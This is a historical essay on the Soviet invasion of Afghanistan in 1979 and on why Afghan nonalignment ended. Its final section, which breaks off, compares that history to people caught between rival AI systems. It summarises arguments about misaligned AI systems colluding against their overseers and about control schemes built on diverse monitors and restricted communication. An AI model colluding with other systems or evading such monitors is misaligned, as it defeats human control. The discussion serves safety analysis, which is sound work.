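When the Politburo met again on Sunday, Andropov was the first to argue against sending troops. He said Afghanistan was too poor, too religious and too illiterate for socialism, and that the Soviet Union could save the revolution there only with its own bayonets, which was "entirely inadmissible". Gromyko, who had spoken strongly the day before, now supported him completely. He said the Afghan army was unreliable, so Soviet soldiers would have to shoot at the Afghan people. He added that the United Nations Charter would not justify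 an intervention, because Afghanistan was facing a revolt, not a foreign attack. The nonaligned countries would turn against Moscow, and China would benefit.

Gromyko also warned that sending troops would endanger détente with the West, a planned meeting between Brezhnev and Carter, and SALT II, a nearly completed US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Kosygin saw serious disadvantages and no benefits. Ustinov agreed to rule out sending troops.

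The bad news from Herat explains much of this reversal. On Saturday the members had heard that part of the 17th division was still loyal, but by Sunday they believed that all of it had joined the rebels, and Kosygin had reported Taraki's admission that almost nobody supported him. The members may also have learned overnight what Brezhnev thought. After Saturday's session Kirilenko telephoned Konstantin Chernenko, one of Brezhnev's closest aides, and described its proposals, which Chernenko promised to pass on to Brezhnev. Lyakhovskiy writes that Politburo members habitually tried to learn Brezhnev's opinion and adjusted their own to match. No record shows that they did so on 17 March, but it would help explain why they all changed their minds together.

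Brezhnev attended on Monday and endorsed the refusal, complaining that the Afghan army was collapsing and that the Afghans expected the Soviet Union to do their fighting. He said only that the time was not right to become entangled in the war, which left room for a different decision later. Ustinov also asked permission to form new divisions near the border and hold exercises there, and mentioned that three regiments could reach Afghanistan in about three hours.

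### What Kosygin told Taraki

Taraki flew to Moscow on 20 March. By then government troops had retaken the Herat garrison's barracks after air strikes, so Kosygin could point out that the Afghans had managed without Soviet soldiers. According to some accounts, Soviet aircraft carried out the strikes from bases across the border, but the record of the meeting does not identify the pilots.

Kosygin told Taraki that Soviet troops would make matters worse. They would have to fight some of Taraki's own people, "and people do not forgive such things". He cited the example of the Vietnamese, who had fought the United States without foreign soldiers. Taraki then asked for helicopter pilots and tank crews, and when Kosygin refused, he asked whether he could get them from Cuba or Vietnam. Kosygin said he could not understand why the question kept coming up, since it meant sending people to sit in Afghan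 tanks and shoot at Afghans. He also advised Taraki to treat his officers better, and recalled that Stalin had jailed many good officers and then needed them when war came.

The Soviet Union gave Taraki free military equipment, including 33 infantry fighting vehicles, 50 armoured personnel carriers and 13 helicopters. It also promised 100,000 tons of wheat. Taraki wanted at least 300,000 tons more, because landlords who had lost their land had not sown it. Pakistan had withdrawn an offer of 200,000 tons, and Turkey had turned him down. Kosygin suggested that the Soviet Union could buy 200,000 tons from the Americans if Afghanistan found $40 million to pay for it. The United States had sent 200,000 tons directly to Afghanistan during the drought seven years earlier.

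Brezhnev repeated the refusal to Taraki that evening. On 22 March he told the Politburo that he had also warned Taraki that repression was a "sharp weapon" to be used with extreme caution, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Session on Afghanistan*. But the archive's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Ambassador to Afghanistan A.M. Puzanov and Taraki* shows that Taraki came home with a somewhat different impression. He told Puzanov the same day that Moscow had decided to give military assistance if Iran, Pakistan or another country attacked. This gave Afghan leaders good reason to keep describing the revolt as a foreign invasion.

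### Small units in disguise

In April, Gromyko, Andropov, Ustinov and Boris Ponomarev, head of the Soviet party's international department, submitted a paper on Afghanistan. They attributed the crisis partly to the PDPA's mistakes and "unjustified repression", according to the Cold War International History Project. The Politburo accepted the paper on 12 April. The Hoover Institution's *Invading Afghanistan* quotes the paper's advice to rule out using troops even if new revolts broke out.

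Afghan leaders kept asking for Soviet military help. When Amin requested helicopters with Soviet crews in April, Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote on the message, "This should not be done." Soviet officials turned down similar requests in May, July and August.

Yet the Soviet military presence grew. Afghanistan already had about 550 Soviet advisers in March. On 29 June, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Do What in Afghanistan* (2016), the Politburo approved the same four leaders' proposals for improving the situation. The Hoover Institution's account says these included sending KGB troops disguised as technicians to guard the Soviet embassy, and paratroopers disguised as maintenance staff to guard important Afghan sites. The Politburo also agreed to send a detachment of military intelligence troops if necessary. By late October the Soviet Union had a parachute battalion,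 communications centres, and squadrons of transport aircraft and helicopters in Afghanistan.

These units were too small to fight the rebels, and there is little sign that Soviet leaders sent them to prepare an invasion. Soviet citizens needed protection after Herat, where rebels had killed two advisers. But the units gave the KGB and the army a foothold in Kabul and at Bagram airfield, which made a coup against an Afghan leader much easier to plan.

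### Amin overthrows Taraki

Soviet officials spent the summer trying to weaken Amin, whom they blamed for the worst of the repression. According to American embassy cables that Gibbs cites, they looked for other politicians to bring into the government and tried to strengthen Taraki. Brezhnev received Taraki warmly in Moscow on 10 September.

A few days later Amin survived a shooting at Taraki's residence, arrested Taraki and took over his posts. In early October Amin's men smothered him. Amin let it be known that Soviet representatives had been involved in the shooting. Soviet leaders called this slander, but Amin had some reason to suspect them. Lyakhovskiy confirms that Puzanov had hidden four of Amin's opponents in the embassy and arranged their escape to the Soviet Union. Among them were Watanjar, who had led the tanks into Kabul in April 1978, and Asadullah Sarwari, a former head of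 the secret police.

Taraki's murder seems to have been the turning point in Moscow. Gromyko's deputy, Georgy Kornienko, often discussed the Afghan requests with him between March and October, and they always agreed that sending troops was out of the question. Kornienko (1994), in *When and Why the Decision to Send Troops to Afghanistan Was Made*, recalls that after the murder Gromyko stopped talking about the subject.

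For the moment Soviet leaders concealed their hostility. The four-man commission reported on 29 October that Amin was power-hungry, brutal and treacherous. It advised the Politburo to keep working with him, hide its distrust and hold back heavy weapons. If he began to turn against the Soviet Union, the commission would propose further measures. The Bukovsky Archive's *Amin's Afghanistan* shows that the Politburo approved the report on 31 October, so the commission was still recommending patience about six weeks before the final decision to invade. Lyakhovskiy's text dates the report to 29 November, which wrongly makes it look like an immediate prelude to the invasion.

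### Was Amin turning to Washington?

The October report warned that Amin wanted a more "balanced policy" towards the Western powers, and said he was offering compromises to hostile tribes and the Islamic opposition. Two days earlier, Archer Blood, who was then running the American embassy, had met Amin. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, considers the meeting a "key moment" that increased the Soviet sense of threat.

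Some Soviet officials believed that Amin worked for the CIA. Lyakhovskiy says that PDPA colleagues accused Amin of this in 1977, and that he admitted to "playing" with the agency when he was a student in New York and short of money. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA in 1979, told a conference in 1995 that people overestimated what the agency could do and that Afghanistan had not been a priority. His denial is not conclusive, since the head of an intelligence agency would be unlikely to confirm such a thing. But Gibbs finds no evidence in the American or Soviet documents that the United States even considered an alliance with Amin. The CIA was also giving the rebels a small amount of help in 1979, which makes it less likely that Amin was its agent.

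Marshall Shulman, a former State Department adviser, offered a more likely explanation at the same conference. He thought Amin was seeking more independence from Moscow through contacts with the Americans and Pakistanis, much as Daoud had. Soviet leaders had already seen Egypt move from their camp to the American one, and could easily have mistaken Amin's contacts for a change of sides.

Amin's requests to Moscow are the best evidence that he had not changed sides. On 2 December he asked for a Soviet regiment to fight in Badakhshan, in the north-east, and the next day for Soviet militia to keep order in the northern provinces. He also wanted a Soviet battalion to guard his residence. It would have been reckless for a leader about to defect to the United States to rely on Soviet soldiers for his safety.

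### Andropov's letter

In early December Andropov sent Brezhnev a handwritten letter. Historians know it only from notes that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, took in the Kremlin archive. Andropov warned that Amin's purges had wrecked the party, the army and the administration, and that Amin might turn to the West to stay in power.

The two English versions of Andropov's memo to Brezhnev differ on who Amin's American contact was. In *Personal memorandum Andropov to Brezhnev*, which a translator made from Dobrynin's notes, Amin has secret contacts with "an American agent". In *Andropov personal hand-written memo to Brezhnev*, which another translator made from a recording of Dobrynin reading the notes aloud, he is hiding his contacts with the American chargé d'affaires. The difference matters because meeting a spy would have been good grounds for suspicion, while meeting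 the acting head of an embassy was part of a president's job.

Andropov, the head of the KGB, also reported that Amin had promised tribal leaders a "policy of neutrality". Soviet leaders had been content with a neutral Afghanistan for more than twenty years, but now that a communist party governed the country, Andropov treated a return to neutrality as a threat to the Soviet position there.

In his letter, Andropov proposed a coup. Karmal and Sarwari, both in exile, had told the KGB that they planned to overthrow Amin and might need military help. Andropov thought the two Soviet battalions already in Kabul were "entirely sufficient". He wanted a larger force near the border only as a precaution, though he added that if it went in, it could also deal with the rebels.

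On 4 December, in *Extract from CPSU CC Politburo Decision*, Andropov and Ogarkov proposed sending the detachment of about 500 military intelligence troops that Amin had requested for his protection. The Politburo agreed on 6 December, and aircraft brought 520 men to Bagram on 9 and 10 December. The unit, which Soviet officers called the "Muslim battalion", consisted largely of Central Asians in Afghan uniforms, as Taraki had suggested in March, and its eventual task was to help kill Amin.

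### The meeting of 8 December and the General Staff

Brezhnev met Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, in his private office on 8 December. *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU* (Lyakhovskiy, 1995) lists the dangers that Andropov and Ustinov described. The CIA was supposedly trying to create a new Ottoman empire that would include the southern Soviet republics. American Pershing missiles in Afghanistan could threaten the space centre at Baikonur. Pakistan or Iraq might use Afghan uranium to build nuclear weapons, and Pakistan might annex the north of the country.

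Most of this was speculation. American missiles in Afghanistan would have required an alliance with Amin that nobody in Washington was planning. Khrushchev's fear of an American base in the 1950s had been just as unfounded. The five men prepared two options for replacing Amin with Karmal, one using KGB agents and the other using Soviet troops.

Two days later Ustinov told Ogarkov to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 men. Ogarkov called the idea reckless and said that 75,000 could not stabilise the country. Ustinov asked whether he was going to teach the Politburo its business. Ogarkov objected again the same day to Brezhnev and his inner circle, arguing for a political solution and warning that Afghans had never tolerated foreigners on their soil. They did not accept his advice but put off the final decision.

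Other senior officers shared his doubts. Kornienko says the General Staff cited the American experience in Vietnam. Its leaders also argued that the Soviet Union could not send enough men to control Afghanistan without weakening its forces in Europe and on the Chinese border. The war later bore out these objections.

Ustinov had stopped listening to people who disagreed with him about Afghanistan. General Ivan Pavlovsky, who had spent two months there, reported in the autumn that the Afghan army was stable and could be improved enough to deal with the rebels. Ustinov told him he had not analysed the situation at all. Moscow had replaced Puzanov after seven years as ambassador, and nobody in the leadership asked for his views when he came home. The chief military adviser would soon be replaced too. The KGB's reports were much gloomier than Pavlovsky's. On 11 December another general who knew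 the Afghan army told Ustinov that the KGB was exaggerating the danger. Ustinov showed him a telegram from the KGB's man in Kabul and said that the people there could not agree, but Moscow had to decide.

The gloomy reports had some basis. By Lyakhovskiy's count, the rebels had about 40,000 men at the end of 1979, and the government fully controlled only three provinces. But the rebels had no way of taking Kabul soon, and the reports do not explain why replacing Amin with Karmal would make the regime more popular.

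### The resolution of 12 December

The leaders made their final decision on 12 December. Chernenko wrote it out by hand on a single page, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Resolution # 176/125, Concerning the Situation in "A" [Afghanistan]*. It approves the "evaluations and measures" of Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko and puts the three men in charge of carrying them out. The resolution refers to Afghanistan as "A" and mentions neither troops nor Amin, so historians depend on memoirs to know what the measures were.

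The sources disagree about who attended the meeting. The page lists Brezhnev and ten others as present. Kornienko says that only Brezhnev, Suslov, Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko took part, and that the resolution was prepared afterwards for the rest to sign. The Hoover Institution's account names Brezhnev, Ustinov, Gromyko and Chernenko, but not Andropov. Kornienko's account is probably the most accurate, since the same five men had met on 8 December, and some of the signatures on the page date from 26 December, when Soviet troops were already in Afghanistan. Kosygin did not sign. Lyakhovskiy notes that Kosygin opposed the intervention, while Kornienko says he was ill that day, and both may be true.

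It is also uncertain who pushed hardest for the invasion. Kornienko suspected that Ustinov changed his mind first, though Gibbs cites him as evidence that Andropov pushed hardest. The United States had sent warships to the Persian Gulf that autumn, and after Iranian students took the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November, an American invasion of Iran seemed possible. By Kornienko's account, Ustinov asked why the Soviet Union should hesitate to act in neighbouring Afghanistan if the Americans could act so far from home. Former Soviet officials at the 1995 conference emphasised the KGB's part, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Andropov's letter supports them, since it contained the plan to replace Amin.

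Some of the arguments that had prevailed in March had also weakened. Carter and Brezhnev had signed SALT II in June, but the American Senate had not approved it. On 12 December itself, NATO ministers agreed to put new American missiles in Western Europe. Soviet leaders could still have saved SALT II, however. Only six days earlier, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told Dobrynin that he expected the Senate to approve it by March. The leaders may have thought they were risking less than the treaty because they expected a short operation, in which they would install Karmal, protect him for some months and leave.

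### The invasion and the killing of Amin

Ustinov announced the decision to his senior commanders on 24 December and signed a directive describing the operation as aid to a friendly people. Troops began crossing the border the next day, while transport aircraft landed at Kabul and Bagram. Amin did not resist, because he thought the soldiers were the reinforcements he had requested.

Amin had moved to the Tajbeg Palace, on the southern edge of Kabul. Soviet participants later recalled that a KGB agent poisoned his food on 27 December, but that Soviet doctors who knew nothing of the plot revived him. That evening KGB special forces and the Muslim battalion attacked the palace, and Amin was dead within an hour. Other Soviet units seized the main positions in Kabul. A radio broadcast from Soviet Uzbekistan, presented as coming from Kabul, announced that an Afghan revolutionary council had condemned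 Amin to death and that Karmal now led the country.

Estimates of the size of the force vary, partly because it was growing fast. History Skills' *Why the Soviet Union Invaded Afghanistan in 1979* puts the first wave at about 30,000 men. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*, written soon afterwards, gives a figure of at least 50,000 men and 200 aircraft by 1 January, with a similar number of men waiting north of the border. By the end of January about 100,000 Soviet troops were in the country, more than Ustinov had told Ogarkov to prepare.

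On 31 December *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan*, by Andropov, Gromyko and their colleagues, explained the operation to the party's Central Committee, which nobody had consulted. Soviet officials told friendly foreign parties that the Afghan leadership had asked for the troops and that Moscow had nothing to do with the change of government. Afghan leaders had asked for troops, but Amin, who made the latest requests, was dead, and Karmal had held no office in Afghanistan when the troops crossed the border.

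### Roads, tunnel and airfields

The invasion followed routes that Soviet engineers had built as aid. According to Lyakhovskiy, the General Staff sent one division from Kushka along the concrete road begun in 1959 to Herat and Shindand, towards an airfield that Soviet engineers had helped to build. Another crossed the border river at Termez and headed for Pul-i-Khumri and Kunduz, and part of it continued through the Salang tunnel to Kabul. An airborne division and the rest of a parachute regiment landed at Kabul airport and Bagram, which the Soviet Union had built or rebuilt under the 1956 credit. Without the tunnel and the airfields, the army could hardly have occupied the capital within days in midwinter.

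Many people later concluded that the Soviet Union had built its roads and airfields in Afghanistan for the invasion. Soviet planners probably did give some thought to military use. Bagram was a military airfield from the start, and any Soviet general could see that tanks as well as lorries could use a paved road from the border.

But there is little evidence of a plan to invade. The Afghan government had long wanted a better road over the Hindu Kush, merchants used the Soviet roads heavily, and the Herat road was badly built. In the Politburo's discussions of March 1979, nobody mentioned the roads as an advantage, and most members decided within a day that they did not want to send an army. Kosygin told Taraki that the border stations could handle only 15,000 tons of wheat a month, less than one would expect if the Soviets had been preparing a supply line for an invasion for more than twenty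 years. These records do not show what Soviet planners were thinking in 1956, but they make a long-standing plan improbable.

The river crossing at Termez is also evidence against such a plan. The Soviet Union had not built a permanent bridge there, so in December 1979 army engineers had to lay a floating one before the tanks could cross. The permanent bridge opened in 1982. Soviet forces also used the American-built airport at Kandahar as a major base.

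## Competing explanations of why balancing ended

Afghan nonalignment ended twenty months before the Soviet invasion, though people often treat the two as one event. Robert Rakove, in his interview with CISAC, holds that the coup of April 1978 ended "any meaningful policies of nonalignment in Kabul" because the rebels killed, jailed or exiled the men who had run them. When Soviet troops arrived in December 1979, they came to overthrow a communist leader whose government was already a Soviet client.

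Some explanations fit only the coup or only the invasion. The coup was mostly the work of the Afghan communists and their officers, and Soviet leaders invaded mainly because they feared losing a client.

### A long Soviet plan

Ralph Magnus and Eden Naby trace the invasion, like the coup, to a long Soviet effort to gain control of Afghanistan. As Gibbs summarises their book, they see the invasion as a continuation of Russia's nineteenth-century expansion, with the United States replacing Britain as Russia's rival. On this view, Soviet aid in the 1950s was a first step towards subverting and finally occupying Afghanistan, which would serve as a base for advances into the Middle East and South Asia. American weakness after Vietnam gave Soviet leaders their opportunity.

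Many Americans believed something similar in 1980. Carter called the invasion the greatest threat to peace since the Second World War. According to the National Security Archive, Brzezinski encouraged press reports that Moscow was pursuing an "age-long dream" of reaching the Indian Ocean.

As evidence, Magnus and Naby write that in 1971 Brezhnev asked Zahir Shah to join the Soviet Union and India in dividing up Pakistan, or at least to let Soviet forces cross Afghanistan, and that the king refused and left the meeting shaken. India did go to war with Pakistan that December, so the story is not absurd, but Gibbs checked their note and found that the story rests on an unnamed third-hand source.

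The Politburo's reluctance in March 1979 also counts against them, and Gibbs points out that its members did not discuss Afghanistan as a way to get closer to the Persian Gulf or the Indian Ocean. The historian John Lewis Gaddis reads the newly opened Soviet archives as evidence of an expansionist state, while Melvyn Leffler finds more caution in them. Gibbs thinks the Afghan documents support Leffler.

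### American neglect

Leon Poullada blamed the United States for refusing to arm Afghanistan in the 1940s and 1950s. In a 2025 roundtable, McMahon and colleagues reopened the question of whether Afghanistan mattered enough to deserve more American support. Terry Anderson concludes from Rakove's book that Afghanistan "really was not that important" to either superpower before 1979.

Rakove replies that Afghanistan gained importance from its neighbours. Once Eisenhower had made allies of Iran and Pakistan, both told Washington that their safety depended on which side Afghanistan took. This gave Afghanistan what Rakove calls an "ill-defined, yet volatile, intermediate value". The United States could not win there but was unwilling to lose. Umberto Tulli, another contributor, argues that if the United States did too little, Soviet leaders might feel free to move in, and if it did too much, it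 would face charges of imperialism and have to support a dependent state.

A larger aid programme would probably not have prevented the coup, because roads and wheat did not affect who commanded the tanks outside Kabul. Rakove's more specific criticisms are stronger. He faults Eisenhower for hurrying into the alliance with Pakistan, which Robert McMahon has called "a monumental strategic blunder". He also argues that in the 1970s Washington relied too heavily on three rulers, Daoud, the Shah of Iran and Bhutto of Pakistan, who offered "immediate strength" but "long-term fragility". All three lost power between July 1977 and January 1979.

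### Dependence on Soviet money and arms

Economic dependence on the Soviet Union explains less about why balancing ended than one might expect, because Afghanistan was drawing little new Soviet aid in the early 1970s and Daoud could look for money in Iran and the Gulf.

Military dependence explains more, since the 1978 rebels had Soviet weapons and training. But in the roundtable, Jayita Sarkar asks why India managed to stay mostly nonaligned when Afghanistan could not. India's and Egypt's forces also used Soviet weapons, yet communist officers overthrew neither government, and Egypt left the Soviet camp in the 1970s.

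Soviet arms were therefore dangerous mainly because of conditions in Afghanistan. Daoud had no other large supplier, a few armoured units could take the capital, and the communists had no legal way to compete for power. Tulli adds that the pursuit of American aid weakened the Afghan state by damaging its rulers' legitimacy. This is close to Barnett Rubin's argument about the rentier state, and it would help explain why so few people outside the army came to Daoud's defence.

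### The Afghan communists' own choices

Diego Cordovez, the United Nations mediator in the Afghan war, and the journalist Selig Harrison put much more weight on the Afghans. In their view, the Afghans often manipulated their patrons. Harrison drew on interviews with American, Afghan and Soviet officials, including Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader.

The sequence of events supports the explanations that emphasize Afghan politics. The timing of the coup, the reforms that set off the revolts and the murder of Taraki were all Afghan decisions, and each time Soviet leaders had to deal with the result.

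Anderson, by contrast, still writes in the roundtable that the rebels "and their Soviet military advisers" removed Daoud, but no known document shows that the advisers took part.

However, the Soviet Union had paid Taraki, pressed the two communist factions to reunite in 1977 and equipped the army they used in the coup. Afterward, it chose to sign dozens of aid agreements with the new government rather than keep its distance. The Afghan communists chose when to seize power and how to use it, but without Soviet support they would probably have lost it within months.

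### Alarm on both sides

In Rakove's own explanation, both superpowers found a neutral Afghanistan acceptable in 1977. He told CISAC that the coup, together with rising tension elsewhere, "jolted external actors out of their earlier patterns of competition", and officials in both capitals then assumed the worst about each other. Brzezinski spoke of an "arc of crisis" and feared a Soviet advance towards the Persian Gulf, while Andropov warned of American missile bases and intelligence outposts in Afghanistan.

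Adolph Dubs had doubted the more extravagant theories about Soviet aims, and Rakove writes that his murder in February 1979 removed the most authoritative voice for caution in the American government. The Carter administration then gradually adopted a more hostile policy towards Taraki's government.

American officials were also reacting to events in Iran. After the Shah fled in January 1979, the United States lost two stations there that had monitored Soviet missile tests. It needed this monitoring to check that Moscow was keeping to SALT II. Haslam (2022), in *There Really Was An "Afghan Trap"*, believes Washington saw Afghanistan as a possible new site. If he is right, Andropov's fear of intelligence outposts was less fanciful than his fear of missiles. But Haslam cites no document for this view, and American relations with Kabul were at their worst just when the stations closed.

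Soviet alarm centred on Amin, who officials feared would "do a Sadat", changing sides as Egypt's Anwar Sadat had. Haslam recounts that on 15 October Amin told the departing American chargé d'affaires, Bruce Amstutz, that he was willing to see whomever Washington put in charge of its embassy. Twelve days later he spent forty minutes telling Amstutz's replacement, Archer Blood, that he felt affection for the United States and wanted better relations. A Soviet general recalled intelligence reports that Amin had also agreed to receive an envoy from Pakistan's president at the end of December. According to Cordovez and Harrison, Soviet officials did not know that the Americans had rebuffed Amin.

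For Daoud or Zahir Shah, such conversations would have been routine. For Amin, they helped to persuade Soviet leaders to kill him.

Mutual alarm explains the December 1979 invasion well but the April 1978 coup poorly, since in early 1978 Soviet leaders were not trying to remove Daoud and American officials were hardly paying attention. Even for the invasion, the collapse of détente may have mattered mainly because it removed a restraint. Cordovez and Harrison argue that Soviet leaders thought détente was dead and they had little left to lose. Rakove admits that he still finds the decision to invade hard to believe, since the same men had listed the reasons against it nine months earlier.

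### The "Afghan trap"

In January 1998 the French weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur* published an interview in which Brzezinski seemed to take credit for the invasion. He said that Carter had signed a directive for secret aid to the Afghan rebels on 3 July 1979, nearly six months before Soviet troops arrived, and that he had told Carter the same day that the aid would bring about Soviet intervention. In the translation that Gibbs prints, Brzezinski denied pushing the Russians to intervene but said that "we knowingly increased the probability that they would". He called the operation an excellent idea that had drawn the Russians "into the Afghan trap".

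Critics of American policy still cite the interview, as in *Zbigniew Brzezinski* (Responsible Statecraft's review of a recent biography) and *US Provoked the 1979 Russian Invasion of Afghanistan* (ZNetwork).

Carter did approve aid to the rebels in July. VOA (2025) describes how the decision was made, drawing on *The Myth of the "Afghan Trap"*, an article by the historian Conor Tobin. After the March rising in Herat, American officials became more willing to help the rebels. The CIA consulted Saudi Arabia and Pakistan and drew up options that ranged from propaganda to supplying weapons and training through a third country. Officials judged that military aid might "provoke vigorous Soviet countermeasures" and chose non-lethal aid instead. Carter authorised up to $695,000, less than the value of the University of Wyoming's teaching contract in the 1950s. The CIA had allocated $575,000 of it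 by mid-August.

Tobin concludes that the process "demonstrated caution, rather than an effort to induce an invasion". According to Massachusetts Peace Action's *'Magical Thinking' has Always Guided the US Role in Afghanistan*, which attacks his article, he also points out that the claim that the United States lured the Soviet Union into invading rests "almost solely" on the 1998 interview.

Haslam says that the United States was supplying arms from July and cites Tobin for this, but according to VOA's summary, Tobin's article says the opposite. Carter's order authorising "lethal military" aid, described by the newsletter csloh, is attached to the record of a White House meeting in a file dated 28 December 1979. The order refers to Afghan opponents of "the Soviet intervention", so it must have followed the invasion.

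Haslam's main argument is about deception rather than aid. He writes that by 1979 American codebreakers, using a new supercomputer, could read high-level Soviet messages and knew how anxious Soviet leaders were. He suggests that Brzezinski then only had to let the Soviets intercept communications that made Amin look like an American ally.

Haslam's best witness is William Odom, Brzezinski's military adviser. After a dinner in Cambridge in 2002, Odom said that Brzezinski reacted to news of the invasion by raising a clenched fist and saying, "They have taken the bait." Haslam heard Odom say this, and the historian Odd Arne Westad, who was also there, says he clearly remembers Odom's account. Haslam also cites two Russian memoirs. Vyacheslav Dashichev, a foreign policy adviser, wrote that Brzezinski had sent Moscow false reports of a planned American landing in Afghanistan. General Valentin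 Varennikov accused the CIA of spreading disinformation just before the invasion.

Odom's story is good evidence that Brzezinski was pleased, but it does not show what the bait was or whether it worked. Dashichev was relying on what he learned afterwards, and Varennikov had an obvious reason to blame the CIA for a war that his army had failed to win. Haslam has not found any planted message, but he answers that governments often keep no records of such operations, citing the CIA's plots to kill Fidel Castro. That is a fair warning against trusting the archives too much, but it makes his theory almost impossible to disprove.

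The theory also seems unnecessary. Amin really was courting American diplomats, so nobody had to forge evidence of it. The Politburo refused his government's requests for troops in July and August, after Carter had approved the aid, and was still recommending patience at the end of October. Tulli notes that events in Afghanistan repeatedly surprised the White House in 1978 and 1979, which would be unlikely if it had been directing them.

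Gibbs suggests allowing for vanity in the interview, since Brzezinski came close to claiming personal credit for the fall of communism. In July, Brzezinski probably saw the risk of a Soviet intervention and did not mind it much. There is little evidence that he caused the invasion, and he could not have caused the end of nonalignment, which came more than a year earlier.

### Was Afghanistan absorbed?

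In 1961 American officials warned the Afghan government of its "eventual absorption" by the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union later occupied Afghanistan and installed Karmal, but "absorption" is a poor description because the Soviets annexed no territory and withdrew their army in 1989 under an agreement signed in Geneva in 1988.

Soviet leaders may have wanted to leave Afghanistan much sooner. Cordovez and Harrison believe that Andropov was looking for a negotiated withdrawal soon after he succeeded Brezhnev in 1982. They also found that some American officials, including the CIA director, William Casey, wanted to keep Soviet troops there and increase their losses. Gibbs finds the evidence about the Americans compelling but doubts that every reader will accept the claim about Andropov.

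The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses a more precise term, "state death", for a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) counts some occupations as state deaths even when the invader wants no land, such as the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. The Soviet occupation is a borderline case by this definition. Karmal could hardly have run a foreign policy that Moscow opposed, but his government never formally gave up the right to do so. The treaty that followed the British invasion of 1878 fits the definition better, because it formally gave Britain control over Afghan foreign policy.

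### How buffer states die

Fazal also tests whether a position between rivals is dangerous in itself. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), she argues that each rival has a reason to seize the country between them first, because it fears the other will and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

To test this, she needed a list of all the states that had existed. The usual list, from the Correlates of War research project, left out many states outside Europe. Fazal explains in *State Membership in the International System* that she searched British and French archives for treaties with the missing states and added those with enough people to qualify. She then used event history analysis, a statistical method for estimating what makes an event more or less likely over time. Buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, while military and economic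 power were only weakly related to survival.

Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared about every three years, or a little over forty in all, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. Roughly a quarter of all states in that period died violently. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance made recovery more likely.

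A newer study supports her main finding. In *How States Die*, Lemke widens the definition of a state to include groups that govern territory without diplomatic recognition, such as Somaliland. His data on these groups begin in 1810, according to Gleditsch's note on the book. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), evidently a chapter of the same book, finds strong evidence that buffer states are more likely to die, partly because they lose more wars. It finds no support for the alternative theory that territorial disputes cause both buffer states and state deaths. That theory would also fit Afghanistan poorly, because its main territorial dispute was with Pakistan, not with the Soviet Union, which invaded it.

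Fazal's argument fits the invasion quite well, since Soviet leaders feared that their rival was about to gain Afghanistan and acted first. The argument also casts doubt on Rakove's view that the superpowers should have formalised their acceptance of a neutral Afghanistan. If rivals cannot make such promises believable, a written agreement might not have reassured Andropov in 1979. It also would not have stopped Afghan officers from overthrowing Daoud, a danger of a kind that Fazal's theory does not cover.

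Fazal's research also helps to explain why Afghanistan survived as a state. Violent state death almost ceased after 1945, as governments came to treat existing borders as fixed. Powerful states still invaded weaker ones, but they usually replaced the government and kept the borders, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam did in Cambodia in 1978. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal argues that the rule against conquest is now breaking down.

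### Finland

Finland is a rough test of whether bordering the Soviet Union was enough to doom a neutral country. Gibbs describes Afghanistan between 1954 and 1978 as a "third world Finland", because its foreign policy leaned towards Moscow while its domestic politics stayed fairly free of Soviet influence. Finland also had a long Soviet border and lay much closer to Leningrad and Moscow than Afghanistan did. The Soviet Union had attacked it in 1939 and taken some of its territory. In a 1948 treaty, Finland promised to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Finnish leaders then stayed out of Western alliances and took care not to offend Moscow, but they kept free elections and a market economy, and the Soviet army did not invade again.

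Finland differed from Afghanistan in ways relevant to the coup of 1978. Its communists were legal from 1944, won seats in parliament and served in coalition governments, so they had less reason to plot with army officers. Finland trained its own officers and bought combat aircraft from Britain and Sweden as well as from the Soviet Union. It also paid for its government mainly by taxing its people. But Finland was also much richer, and its army had shown in the winter of 1939-40 that an invader would suffer heavy losses, so the comparison cannot show which differences mattered most.

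## What the case suggests for people between rival AI systems

Some people who worry about advanced AI have considered a strategy much like Daoud's. If several powerful AI systems had aims that conflicted with ours and with one another's, people might stay safe by making the systems compete for human cooperation. An AI system is "misaligned" if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and "collusion" here means AI systems secretly working together against the people trying to control them.

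### The case that collusion is avoidable

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can make collusion a losing strategy, even for selfish systems. He thinks AI systems collude more easily when they are few and similar, and when a plot can survive some refusals. Collusion is also easier when they communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that the others are in the same position. Developers can make it harder by using many different systems, giving them opposing jobs, restricting their communication and setting them separate tasks.

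Differences between AI reviewers can make a plot easier to stop. Suppose that each of twenty reviewers has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a plot, and that one exposure is enough to stop it. The plot survives about 12 per cent of the time if the reviewers act independently (0.9 to the power of 20), but 90 per cent of the time if they are copies that always make the same choice.

In Drexler's scheme, competing models suggest plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, and specialised systems carry out the work while others monitor it. People direct these systems instead of bargaining with them. An Afghan prime minister had no such authority over his patrons. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* is also optimistic about having many AI systems. It proposes bringing them into a civilisation that already relies on voluntary cooperation, instead of building one dominant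 system.

### The case that rivals would combine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin*. He expects twenty superintelligences (systems far more capable than any human) to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, even if they all have different goals. He argues that people could not join such an agreement because they cannot reason reliably about the systems' code.

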